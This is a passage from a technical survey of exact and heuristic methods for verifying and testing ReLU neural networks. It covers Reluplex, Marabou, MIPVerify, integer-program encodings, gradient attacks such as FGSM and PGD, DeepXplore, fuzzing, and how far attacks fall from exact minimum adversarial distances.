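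NP-completeness describes how the worst case grows with network size, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard. Sälzer and Lange's simplest construction uses a single hidden layer with two ReLUs per variable and one per clause. A network with 300 ReLUs can therefore encode a 3-SAT problem with 50 variables and 200 clauses, which modern programs solve almost instantly. The hours that Reluplex spent on ACAS Xu reflect the particular networks, properties and algorithm, and no one could have predicted them from the theorem.

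The hard cases also don't depend on precisely chosen weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard assumption, no exact method has a polynomial expected running time on all networks after random noise is added to every weight and bias. Soltanalian notes that the result applies to worst-case starting networks and does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

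### Why few inputs help

The number of inputs limits how many activation patterns can occur. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, and the same kind of count works in higher dimensions. With five inputs, a single layer of 300 ReLUs has at most about 20 billion patterns. With 784 inputs, all 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) are possible. The limit is higher for deeper networks. With five inputs and the 300 ReLUs split into six layers of 50, the same reasoning gives about 2 × 10³⁸.

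According to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear regions. Because d is in the exponent, each extra input can multiply the number of regions. They also prove that, under a common assumption about 3-SAT, no verification algorithm can do much better in the worst case than checking the regions one by one. But if depth can grow without limit, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

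When a network has few inputs, the solver can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 smaller boxes, and fewer ReLUs can switch within each one. Doing the same for 784 pixels would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

In the robustness tests, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that one of the five test points has no adversarial example within a distance of 0.01, and about four hours for a distance of 0.1. The larger distance gives a box with 100,000 times the volume. On a digit image, the same tenfold increase in distance would multiply the volume by 10⁷⁸⁴. Solving time need not grow at that rate, because a solver doesn't search every part of the box separately. However, exact searches on images generally rely on a distance small enough that most ReLUs can't switch.

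### Marabou and later solvers

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a new implementation of the same algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that, by default, no longer repairs ReLUs one at a time. Instead, a procedure called DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU outputs are from their correct values and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it fails, the program splits on the ReLU that has the largest effect on the total.

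Marabou 2.0 also runs bound propagation at each new stage of the search, and it can pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP. Wu and colleagues included this option because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different problems. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs otherwise.

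When the program finds no input, it can also produce a certificate, which is more useful to certifiers than to testers. For each case the program ruled out, the certificate records how to combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, and a separate checker can confirm each contradiction.

Researchers are still developing the idea of postponing exact decisions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a solver that starts with an LP relaxation and enforces exact ReLU behaviour only for selected neurons when the relaxation is inconclusive. The solver would also apply information from each contradiction to other parts of the search. The proposal includes proofs of correctness and a plan for experiments, but no measured speeds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to handle convolutional networks.

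ACAS Xu has become a standard benchmark. The 2026 verification competition included 186 problems on the 45 networks, with an average time limit of just under two minutes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof for property 1, though most of the 2026 tools could use graphics processors.

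The competition also added two sets of ACAS Xu problems in a format that can describe several networks, or several runs of the same network, in one property. Reluplex's side-by-side robustness test checked an early example of such a property.

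## MIPVerify: exact integer programming on larger image classifiers

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied exact search to much larger image classifiers than Fischetti and Jo had. Their tool, MIPVerify, used Gurobi to settle all but 0.31% of the test images for a network with 107,496 ReLUs. Its encoding is close to Fischetti and Jo's, with a 0–1 variable for each ReLU that could be on or off. But MIPVerify searches only a small neighbourhood of the seed, where most of that network's ReLUs don't need this variable because they can't switch.

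### Stable and unstable neurons

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum always lies between L and U for the inputs in the search. If U is at most zero, the neuron is stably inactive and its output is always 0. If L is at least zero, it is stably active and its output always equals its weighted sum. In both cases, one linear equation describes the neuron exactly, so only an unstable neuron, with L below zero and U above zero, needs a 0–1 variable.

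In the toy network from the first section, the weighted sums of a and b are x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂. At the seed (0.6, 0.2), the number of 0–1 variables depends on how much each input may change:

| Largest allowed change | Weighted sum of a | Weighted sum of b | 0–1 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 to 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.65 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.85 | 2 |

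With a limit of 0.1, the MILP is just an LP. Unlike the LPs in the CPLEX coverage tests, it misses nothing, because no other activation pattern occurs within the limit.

MIPVerify also removes labels from the MILP, which uses a 0–1 variable for each label that might have the highest output. If the upper bound on one label's output is below the lower bound on another's, the first label cannot have the highest output, so MIPVerify drops it.

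### Computing cheap bounds first

MIPVerify starts with the quick but loose bounds from interval arithmetic and solves LPs only for neurons that those bounds don't prove stable. It stops tightening a neuron's bounds once they prove it stable, since tighter bounds wouldn't change the neuron's equation. The first layer never needs LPs, because the pixels vary independently, which makes interval arithmetic exact there.

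Tjeng and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to measure what each contributes. They used a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. The times are average seconds per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% |
| LP bounds without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% |
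| Bounds valid for all images, not just the neighbourhood | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% |
| One constant per neuron instead of separate L and U | 4,465 | 133 | 3% |

The third row leaves out about an hour of preparation, which a tester does once per network. Its bounds cover every possible image, as in Fischetti and Jo's approach. In the last row, each neuron uses the larger of −L and U for both limits. This loosens the constraints and probably also the LP bounds for later layers, which would explain the long preparation.

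The full method spends almost all its time computing bounds. For more than 95% of the images, Gurobi then finished without branching on any variable. The choice of solver still affects the running time. Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds per image, while two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK, averaged 19 and 36 seconds, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Cost on networks of different sizes

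Tjeng and colleagues checked whether each test image has an adversarial example within a given L-infinity distance. The main experiments ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight 2.2 GHz virtual processors with 8 GB of memory and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. All the networks in the table were trained for robustness. Adversarial training uses examples from a gradient attack, while certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the network's error within the chosen distance. This bound was computed from either a linear program or its generalisation, a semidefinite program.

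| Network | Training | Distance | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 0% |
| Digits, one layer of 500 | Certified, semidefinite | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 | 16.45% |
| Digits, small convolutional | Certified, linear | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Digits, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 | 3% |
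| Digits, large convolutional | Certified, linear | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified, linear | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Certified, linear | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 | 0.31% |

MIPVerify's running time correlates much more closely with the number of unstable neurons than with the total number of neurons. The large convolutional network has almost 100 times as many ReLUs as the network with a single layer of 500, but a similar number of unstable ones, and MIPVerify was about seven times as fast on it. The two small convolutional digit classifiers have identical architectures, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons as the one with certified training, and it took almost 40 times as long on average.

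The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the running time. The residual network has the most unstable neurons in the table, yet it took less time than several others. MIPVerify could rule out an average of 6.9 labels per image on this network but none on the network with the layer of 500 neurons, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Only 1.8% of the ReLUs were unstable in the residual network, the largest network in these experiments. However, the network mislabeled 73% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images.

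Tjeng and colleagues also compared MIPVerify with Reluplex at finding the closest adversarial example that a network gives a chosen wrong label. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times as fast on small digit classifiers. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap.

### Adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed

MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded, and it also found examples that PGD had missed. PGD is a gradient attack that steps repeatedly towards a wrong label and moves the image back whenever it leaves the allowed neighbourhood. The table shows these results for four small convolutional digit classifiers, each with certified training for a different distance. It counts only images that the network labels correctly before any change.

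| Distance | Images with an adversarial example | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 (43%) |

These totals are exact, because MIPVerify settled all 10,000 test images for each network. PGD missed most often when the nearest adversarial example was almost as far away as the limit allowed. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore look robust when tested with PGD if most of its adversarial examples lay just inside the limit. Their analysis of the misses used only one random starting point per image, so a more thorough attack would probably have found some of the missed examples.

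A person also needs to check the examples at distance 0.4, where a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, leaving little contrast in the digit.

A tester can run PGD on every seed first and give the solver only the seeds for which PGD finds no adversarial example. At a distance of 0.4, this leaves 6,078 images for MIPVerify, which finds 976 new adversarial examples. It averages 5.1 seconds per image, so each new example takes about half a minute of solving. At 0.1, MIPVerify would examine 9,589 images to find 27 new examples, taking about 21 minutes per example. Most of the remaining solving time goes into proofs.

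### Using an attack to shrink the integer program

An attack can also help when the tester wants the closest adversarial example. The closest example can't be farther away than the one the attack found, so the tester can limit the search to that distance and recompute the bounds for the smaller neighbourhood, where fewer neurons are unstable. This tightens the relaxation, which the heuristic start that Fischetti and Jo suggested doesn't do.

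In the toy network, suppose an attack on the seed (0.6, 0.2) finds (0.5, 0.3), which has the label "yes" and lies at a distance of 0.1. Both neurons are stable within that distance, so a single LP is enough. It returns the same point as the LP in the first section, (0.525, 0.275), but this time it also proves that no closer input has that label. A search over the whole square would have needed two 0–1 variables. If the attack had found only a distant example, the distance limit would have been looser and would have removed few of these variables or none.

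### Training for easier search

A robustly trained network has to keep its label fixed near each training image while still telling different images apart. Tjeng and colleagues think this makes many neurons stable near those images. The effect can be specific to the distance used in training. For the small convolutional digit classifier with certified training at 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rises sharply once the distance exceeds 0.102. Fast results at 0.1 therefore don't show that MIPVerify would be fast at 0.15 on the same network.

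Removing small weights also makes the search faster. Tjeng and colleagues took the slow network with one layer of 500 neurons and set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and timeouts fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. Setting 90% of the first layer's weights to zero cut the time to 22 seconds, but raised the error to 4.93% and made more images vulnerable. Removing weights produces a different network, so a tester needs to run each adversarial example on the original before counting it as a fault there.

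Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) showed in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that training networks to have many zero weights was enough to make some previously intractable problems solvable. Training for stable ReLUs as well sped up the search by a further factor of 4 to 13.

These methods help developers who can choose how to train their network, but not a tester who receives a finished one. The ordinarily trained networks in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments have only 40 and 60 hidden neurons. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, later ran MIPVerify on larger digit classifiers that apparently also had ordinary training. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it timed out on 47 of 100 images, even with a distance of only 0.018, a faster computer and a limit of 2,000 seconds. That network has about a sixtieth as many ReLUs as the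 residual network, on which MIPVerify left 0.31% of the images undecided.

### Tighter constraints for each neuron

Tightening the relaxation of the neurons that remain unstable can also speed up the search. The usual big-M constraints use only a neuron's weighted sum, not the individual inputs that produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* shows how loose the resulting relaxation can be. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the output is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of n/2, which is 392 for a neuron with 784 inputs.

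The earlier example of y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how to remove such errors. One more inequality, with z as the neuron's 0–1 variable, corrects the relaxation's output of 0.25 at (1, 0):

y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z

If the neuron is off, z and y are 0 and the inequality holds because x₂ is never negative. If it is on, y equals x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which is at most x₂ − 0.5 because x₁ is at most 1. At (1, 0), the inequality becomes y ≤ −0.5z. Since y can't be negative, both z and y must be 0.

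This inequality keeps x₂ as a variable and replaces x₁ with its upper limit. A neuron with n inputs has one such inequality for every choice of which inputs to keep, or 2ⁿ in total. No solver could list them all for a neuron with 784 inputs. But for any fractional solution, a program can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to n by choosing separately for each input whether to keep it. The solver then adds only the inequalities it needs. On MNIST verification problems, a few rounds of adding inequalities this way made Gurobi faster by orders of magnitude.

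The full set of inequalities gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, but the relaxation of a whole network can still be loose. Each added inequality also enlarges the LP that the solver must solve at every branch. A tighter formulation can therefore be much slower to solve, as Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *FormuEvo* for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. With ten minutes per instance, the formulation with the tightest known relaxation solved none of 100 instances with 100 cities, while a looser formulation solved all of them, typically in about eight seconds.

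### Fewer 0–1 variables: SART

Xu and colleagues show that some unstable neurons in the last hidden layer don't need a 0–1 variable. In the toy network, y = a − 2b + 0.5. When the solver minimizes y, it lowers a as far as the constraints allow. The constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1 are then enough, because the smallest a they allow is the larger of 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the ReLU's output. Neuron b still needs a 0–1 variable, because the solver raises b as far as it can. When the solver maximizes y, a needs the variable and b doesn't, so the two problems together need two 0–1 variables instead of four.

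The saving disappears in earlier layers because those neurons affect the objective only through further ReLUs. Xu and colleagues partly get around this by computing bounds one layer at a time. While the program computes bounds for a given layer, the layer before it is temporarily the last one, so the saving applies there.

The tests covered digit classifiers ranging from five layers of 50 neurons to nine layers of 200, and two smaller CIFAR-10 networks. Compared with the standard encoding, SART reduced the average time by 1.8–23.5% with timeouts counted as 2,000 seconds, and by 10.0–34.4% with timeouts excluded.

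The full tool, LayerABS, first tries bound propagation, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if both attempts fail. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it timed out 25 times and averaged 777 seconds, compared with 47 timeouts and 1,199 seconds for MIPVerify. Most of this gain comes from working in stages, since LayerABS with the standard encoding already averaged 812 seconds and timed out 26 times.

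LayerABS is better at proving robustness than at producing test inputs. Across the six digit classifiers and 600 images, it found 19 adversarial examples, while MIPVerify found 14 and Marabou found 29, although Marabou timed out far more often than the other two. For a tester comparing solvers, the number of adversarial examples found is therefore a better measure than the timeout rate, which may be lower only because a solver proved more images robust.

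### A language model that rewrites the integer program

FormuEvo searches for faster formulations automatically. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes programs that build a Gurobi model. The system times each program on small instances, keeps the eight best and prompts the language model for variations, using solver statistics such as the number of branches to guide improvements. It repeats this for five generations.

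One of Yuan and colleagues' test problems was to find the smallest total change to an input that gives it a chosen wrong label. The harder instances used networks that apparently had 40 inputs, 160 hidden neurons and 20 outputs. The new formulation solved 86 of 100 instances within ten minutes each, while the starting formulation solved 71. The typical time fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds.

However, the starting formulation was weak because it used one constant for both bounds of each neuron, which had been the most damaging change in Tjeng and colleagues' experiment. The new version makes a major improvement by using separate lower and upper bounds, as MIPVerify and Fischetti and Jo already did. It also splits each input's change into an increase and a decrease. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much each revision contributed, so the threefold gain doesn't show that the language model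 improved on MIPVerify.

### Encodings for Ising machines

An Ising machine is special-purpose hardware that looks for good settings of many two-valued units, called spins. Spins are scarce, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to use as few as possible in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. They number the linear pieces of an activation function in binary, so a function with 32 pieces needs five 0–1 variables instead of 32.

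The new encoding uses one 0–1 variable per ReLU, the same as the standard MILP. On a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, it halved the number of 0–1 variables compared with an encoding that uses one per piece, or two per ReLU. Its advantage over the standard MILP is for curved activation functions, which it approximates with many small steps.

The Ising machine proposes an activation pattern, and an ordinary LP solver checks whether any input produces it. If none does, the program looks for a small group of on/off choices that can't occur together and excludes every pattern that contains them. These exclusions made the search up to 13.4 times as fast as standard baselines. The speed-up comes from better exclusions, so it doesn't show that an Ising machine would be faster than Gurobi.

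Li and colleagues prove that, for a network with n inputs, a contradictory group never needs more than n + 1 choices from the layer where the contradiction appears. This is a strong guarantee for networks with five inputs, such as those used for aircraft collision avoidance. With 784 pixels, the limit is 785 choices, which is too high to be useful for a layer of 64 neurons.

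## Gradient search for test inputs on VGG16

MIPVerify could search a network with 107,496 ReLUs because few of them could switch near each seed. VGG16, a classifier of everyday photographs, has about 13.6 million ReLUs. Its second layer alone has 3.2 million neurons with 576 weights each, so an LP covering it would contain about 1.85 billion nonzero coefficients. The LP for the largest of the ten digit classifiers in the CPLEX coverage tests has about 82,000. Sun and colleagues judged LPs hard to apply to networks with millions of neurons, so they used gradient search for VGG16 and for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Gradient search also handles curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which their LP cannot express.

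### A single gradient step

The gradient lists how fast an output changes with each input value. Computing it takes a forward pass, which runs the network on the input, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, write this as

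x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ error))

where "clip" keeps the pixels between 0 and 1.

At the seed (0.6, 0.2) in the toy network, y is 0.5 − 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the label is "no". The gradient of y is (−2, 2), so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ increases y. With ε = 0.05 the step reaches (0.55, 0.25), where y is −0.1 and the label is still "no". With ε = 0.1 it reaches (0.5, 0.3), where y is 0.1 and the label is "yes". Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values of ε leads to 0.075, the same minimum the LP found.

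The gradient search and the LP agree because, within one linear region, moving every input value the full distance in the direction that helps changes the output as much as possible for a given L-infinity distance. The LP is more useful when the new input must also meet other conditions, such as leaving most neurons in their current state.

### The algorithm and its sets of neurons

Sun and colleagues' coverage tests have many such conditions. For sign-sign coverage, a condition neuron and a decision neuron in the next layer must both switch, while the rest of the condition neuron's layer keeps its state. Their gradient search works as follows:

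1. Take an image x₁ from the dataset, and use FGSM to produce a second image x₂ and an initial step size ε.
2. If x₁ and x₂ together meet the coverage condition, return them.
3. Otherwise, adjust ε by binary search.
4. Check the neurons outside the target pair. If too many have switched, move x₂ back towards x₁ by subtracting ε times the gradient. If they are as they should be, x₂ has not moved far enough, so add ε times the gradient instead.
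5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of steps, start again with another image.

In step 4, the search follows the gradient of the network's own output. The program uses the target neurons only to check the condition, so the search succeeds only if a suitable image happens to lie along its path. The LP, by contrast, includes the required neuron states as constraints.

Sun and colleagues define their criteria for features, which are sets of neurons in the same layer, and treat a single neuron as a set of one. This definition fits the way machine-learning libraries group neuron values into arrays. They also call single-neuron pairs the hardest case for test generation. On VGG16 each decision is still one neuron, but the condition can be any set of neurons up to a fixed share of its layer. In the first layer, 0.1% is about 3,200 neurons. This makes the search somewhat easier, since changing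 many pixels at once is likely to switch many neurons in a layer of that size.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and VGG16

On CIFAR-10 the search reached more than 90% sign-sign coverage, and on average 84.36% of the tests were adversarial, compared with 5.8–18.9% of the tests the LPs produced for the digit classifiers. The networks and images differ, but starting from FGSM probably explains much of the increase, because FGSM is itself an attack and x₂ may already have a wrong label before the search is applied to any neuron. Running FGSM alone on the same images would show how much the coverage condition contributes.

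For VGG16, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 feature pairs at random. When condition sets were limited to 0.1% of a layer, 10.5% of the tests were adversarial. The share rose to 13.6% with a limit of 0.5% and to 14.6% with a limit of 1%, but smaller sets gave adversarial examples closer to the seed. They report no coverage figure for VGG16, so these results don't show how often the search failed to cover a pair.

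About half the pixels changed in each adversarial example, but by very little. In one published case, VGG16 labels a traffic light "lipstick" although no pixel value changed by more than 0.26. In another experiment, which required the decision neuron to exceed its highest value on the training data, 22.7% of the tests were adversarial examples, at an average distance of 3.49. That distance is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the scale is probably 0 to 255. If so, the traffic light's pixels changed by at most about a quarter of a grey level, and saving the image as an ordinary file would restore the original exactly.

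### Repeated steps

FGSM assumes that the gradient at the seed stays valid for the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can change direction when it enters another linear region. After every step, it moves any pixel that differs from the seed by more than α back to that limit. PGD searches for the largest error within a distance α of the seed.

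The Carlini–Wagner attack tries to minimise the distance itself. It minimises

distance(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

where g is the amount by which the chosen wrong label's score trails the highest other score, or zero once it leads. A larger constant c gives more weight to changing the label. Both attacks come from security research, but *RobOT* (2021) notes that several papers use them directly to generate tests.

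### DeepXplore's joint objective

These attacks need a seed whose label the tester trusts. *DeepXplore* uses unlabelled seeds and looks for inputs on which several networks disagree. It starts from an image that all the networks assign to the same class c, picks one network j at random, and uses gradient steps to increase

Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers every network except j. Increasing the first two terms keeps the other networks predicting class c while pushing network j toward a different answer. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

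DeepXplore can restrict the changes by editing the gradient before each step. To simulate different lighting, it brightens or darkens all pixels by the same amount, depending on the average of the gradient. It can also limit changes to one rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens. Such changes can be much larger than a typical L-infinity limit and still leave the picture recognisable.

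DeepXplore compared VGG16 with two other classifiers on ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday photographs. It found 1,969 differences for VGG16 from 2,000 seeds. Finding the first difference between the three networks took about a second on a laptop with the best step size and 9.3 seconds with the smallest. DeepXplore counts only 14,888 neurons in VGG16 because it averages over positions, in effect treating each feature map as one neuron.

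DeepXplore works less well when the networks are similar. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training data differed by a single image, but needed 257 steps on average when the data differed by 10,000 images. A developer comparing a slightly retrained network with its predecessor may therefore get few tests.

### Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Basic fuzzing needs no gradient. A fuzzer picks a seed from a queue, changes it at random, runs the network on the result, and keeps the new input as a seed if it increases coverage. TensorFuzz adds noise to images and uses a nearest-neighbour search on neuron values to check whether an input has triggered new behaviour. DLFuzz makes small changes intended to activate more neurons, then compares the network's predictions before and after, so it doesn't need a second network.

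*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested 84 fuzzing set-ups on four image datasets, combining seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds. Its fuzzer applies changes such as fog, rain and motion blur, and counts every resulting misclassification as a fault. It sets no L-infinity limit, because realistic weather can change every pixel substantially.

The strategy for choosing seeds had a large effect. With TensorFuzz's strategy, only 7% of the available seeds led to a misclassification, because the fuzzer kept returning to the same few. The share was 65% with the strategy from DeepHunter, another fuzzer, and 78% with a new strategy that spreads attempts more evenly.

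The coverage criterion mainly affected the running time. A campaign averaged about two hours with the fastest criterion, which tracks how the network's internal representations of each class are spread out. It took more than two days with the slowest, which divides each neuron's range into sections for the inputs to cover. Retraining on the generated images raised accuracy on unseen fuzzed images by 77.5 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on the original test images by 0.37 points. The gains were similar for all seven criteria, so there is little reason to use a slow one. But all 84 set-ups used a coverage criterion, so the comparison doesn't show whether coverage guidance is better than random changes alone.

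Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, keeps the best, combines and alters them, and repeats, instead of making independent random changes. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) describe each candidate with three lists: which areas of the image to alter, whether to change their contrast, blur or brightness, and by how much. They optimize for three coverage criteria at once because the criteria conflict. For example, an image that pushes a neuron beyond its usual range doesn't cover the sections within that range.

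To keep images recognisable, the program allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. On VGG16 the improved search raised several coverage scores by about 12%, compared with about 40% on small digit classifiers. However, coverage is a poor guide to the number of faults a test suite finds.

### Generators that keep images realistic

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) points out that pixel changes often leave artefacts that would not appear in a real photograph. A network's mistake on such an image may reveal little about how it performs in use. Many newer tools therefore search the compressed representation of a generative model, which has learned what plausible images look like, and convert the result back into pixels.

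*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that takes one step of this kind for each test. An encoder turns the seed, say a handwritten 8, and an image of another class, say a 9, into lists of numbers called latent codes. LATTE moves the code of the 8 a chosen distance towards that of the 9. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, which keeps it close to codes that represent real images, and decodes it into a picture. LATTE repeats this with other target images to explore different directions around the same seed.

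LATTE needs only the tested network's outputs, so it works without access to the weights. On five datasets, including ImageNet, it found more failures, and more varied ones, than three earlier tools that also search latent codes.

It is difficult to decide whether a changed prediction is wrong (the oracle problem). An 8 moved towards a 9 may become an actual 9, and the network would then be right to change its answer. Duan and colleagues therefore treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not necessarily an error. They also run tests that compare two networks on the same image.

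People can tell the two cases apart, but this requires the labelling work that automatic generation was meant to avoid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared automated validity checks with human assessments and examined whether generated images keep their original label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) used 364 human evaluations to compare three kinds of generative model on five classification tasks. On ImageNet, diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced more valid images that the classifier got wrong than the other two kinds did.

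Diffusion models take more computing power to train, and steering them towards a particular kind of test usually requires a specially prepared dataset. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) proposes adapting the model separately for each image to avoid needing that dataset.

### Computing time per test

On a 2017 graphics card, one prediction and one gradient for VGG16 took about 120 milliseconds in total. A 40-step PGD attack would take about five seconds per image at that rate, or less if the card processed many images together. CPLEX took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds to solve a single LP for digit classifiers with a few hundred hidden neurons, and VGG16 has about 36,000 times as many ReLUs as the largest of them.

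The time for a gradient step grows roughly in proportion to the arithmetic needed to run the network. It does not depend on the number of unstable neurons, which largely determines how long an exact search takes. Fuzzers and evolutionary methods can skip the backward pass, but they usually need to try many more candidates.

### How far attacks fall short of the exact minimum

Gradient search saves time but gives less certainty. Sun and colleagues note that a failed search does not prove that no example exists. Even when the search succeeds, there may be a closer example. Researchers have measured the difference on small networks.

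Carlini and colleagues used a digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels on each of ten images. In each search, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a first example with that label. Reluplex then repeatedly checked whether a closer one existed, narrowing the range of possible distances until the result was within 0.001 of the minimum. For L-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches. The exact minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's distance.

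In many cases the difference was larger than the average, with the exact minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. The same attack found the exact solution when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first moves helped little.

In the toy network, a search can fail even when the gradient is informative at the start. Suppose the task is to reach y ≥ 1 from (0.6, 0.2). Each FGSM step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.8 and neuron a never switches on. Once the search passes (0.4, 0.4), y stays at 0.5 and the gradient is zero. The integer program found a solution at (0.6, 0.9).

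Exact minima can also settle whether a defence works. Carlini and colleagues retrained the classifier on adversarial examples from a gradient attack. For the 35 searches that Reluplex finished on both the original and retrained classifiers, the average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This improvement holds against every possible attack on those images with those target labels.

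Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison, using more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran six attacks plus random noise on each image, kept the closest adversarial example, and used MIPVerify to compute the exact minimum distance.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess distance, thorough settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
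| Average excess distance, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Excess below one grey level, thorough settings | 79.8% of images | 98.4% of images |
| Left out because MIPVerify did not prove the minimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |

The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the thorough attacks and MIPVerify together took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. A simple linear formula could also correct most of the excess. For estimating how robust a small network is on average, the exact solver therefore adds little for its computing time.

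A small average excess can still matter when a test uses a fixed limit, as in the MIPVerify experiments, where most of the examples PGD missed were close to the limit.

Both comparisons also leave out the searches the solver could not finish, and attacks may do worse on those. The largest network in Marro and Lombardi's experiments had about 80,000 weights, while VGG16 has about 138 million. Nobody knows the exact minima for VGG16, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

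### Obscured gradients

Gradient search works poorly on some networks because their gradients provide almost no information. Suppose the toy network first rounded each input to one decimal place. Its output would then change only in jumps, so its gradient would be zero almost everywhere. An attack starting at (0.6, 0.2) would never move, and the network would look robust even though (0.5, 0.3) would still get the label "yes".

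Researchers have mistaken this effect for real robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Many of these had obscured the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient often makes the attack work again. A search that uses only the network's outputs can also work despite the rounding, if its changes are large enough to alter the rounded values.

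## Graphics processors in place of linear-program solvers: α,β-CROWN and VNN-COMP

Gradient search is practical on VGG16 because graphics processors are good at the matrix arithmetic it needs, but failing to find an input doesn't prove that none exists. Bound propagation uses the same hardware to compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. Combined with branch and bound, it gives a complete method that needs no LP solver. The leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, has verified properties of VGG16.

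### Why linear programs became the bottleneck

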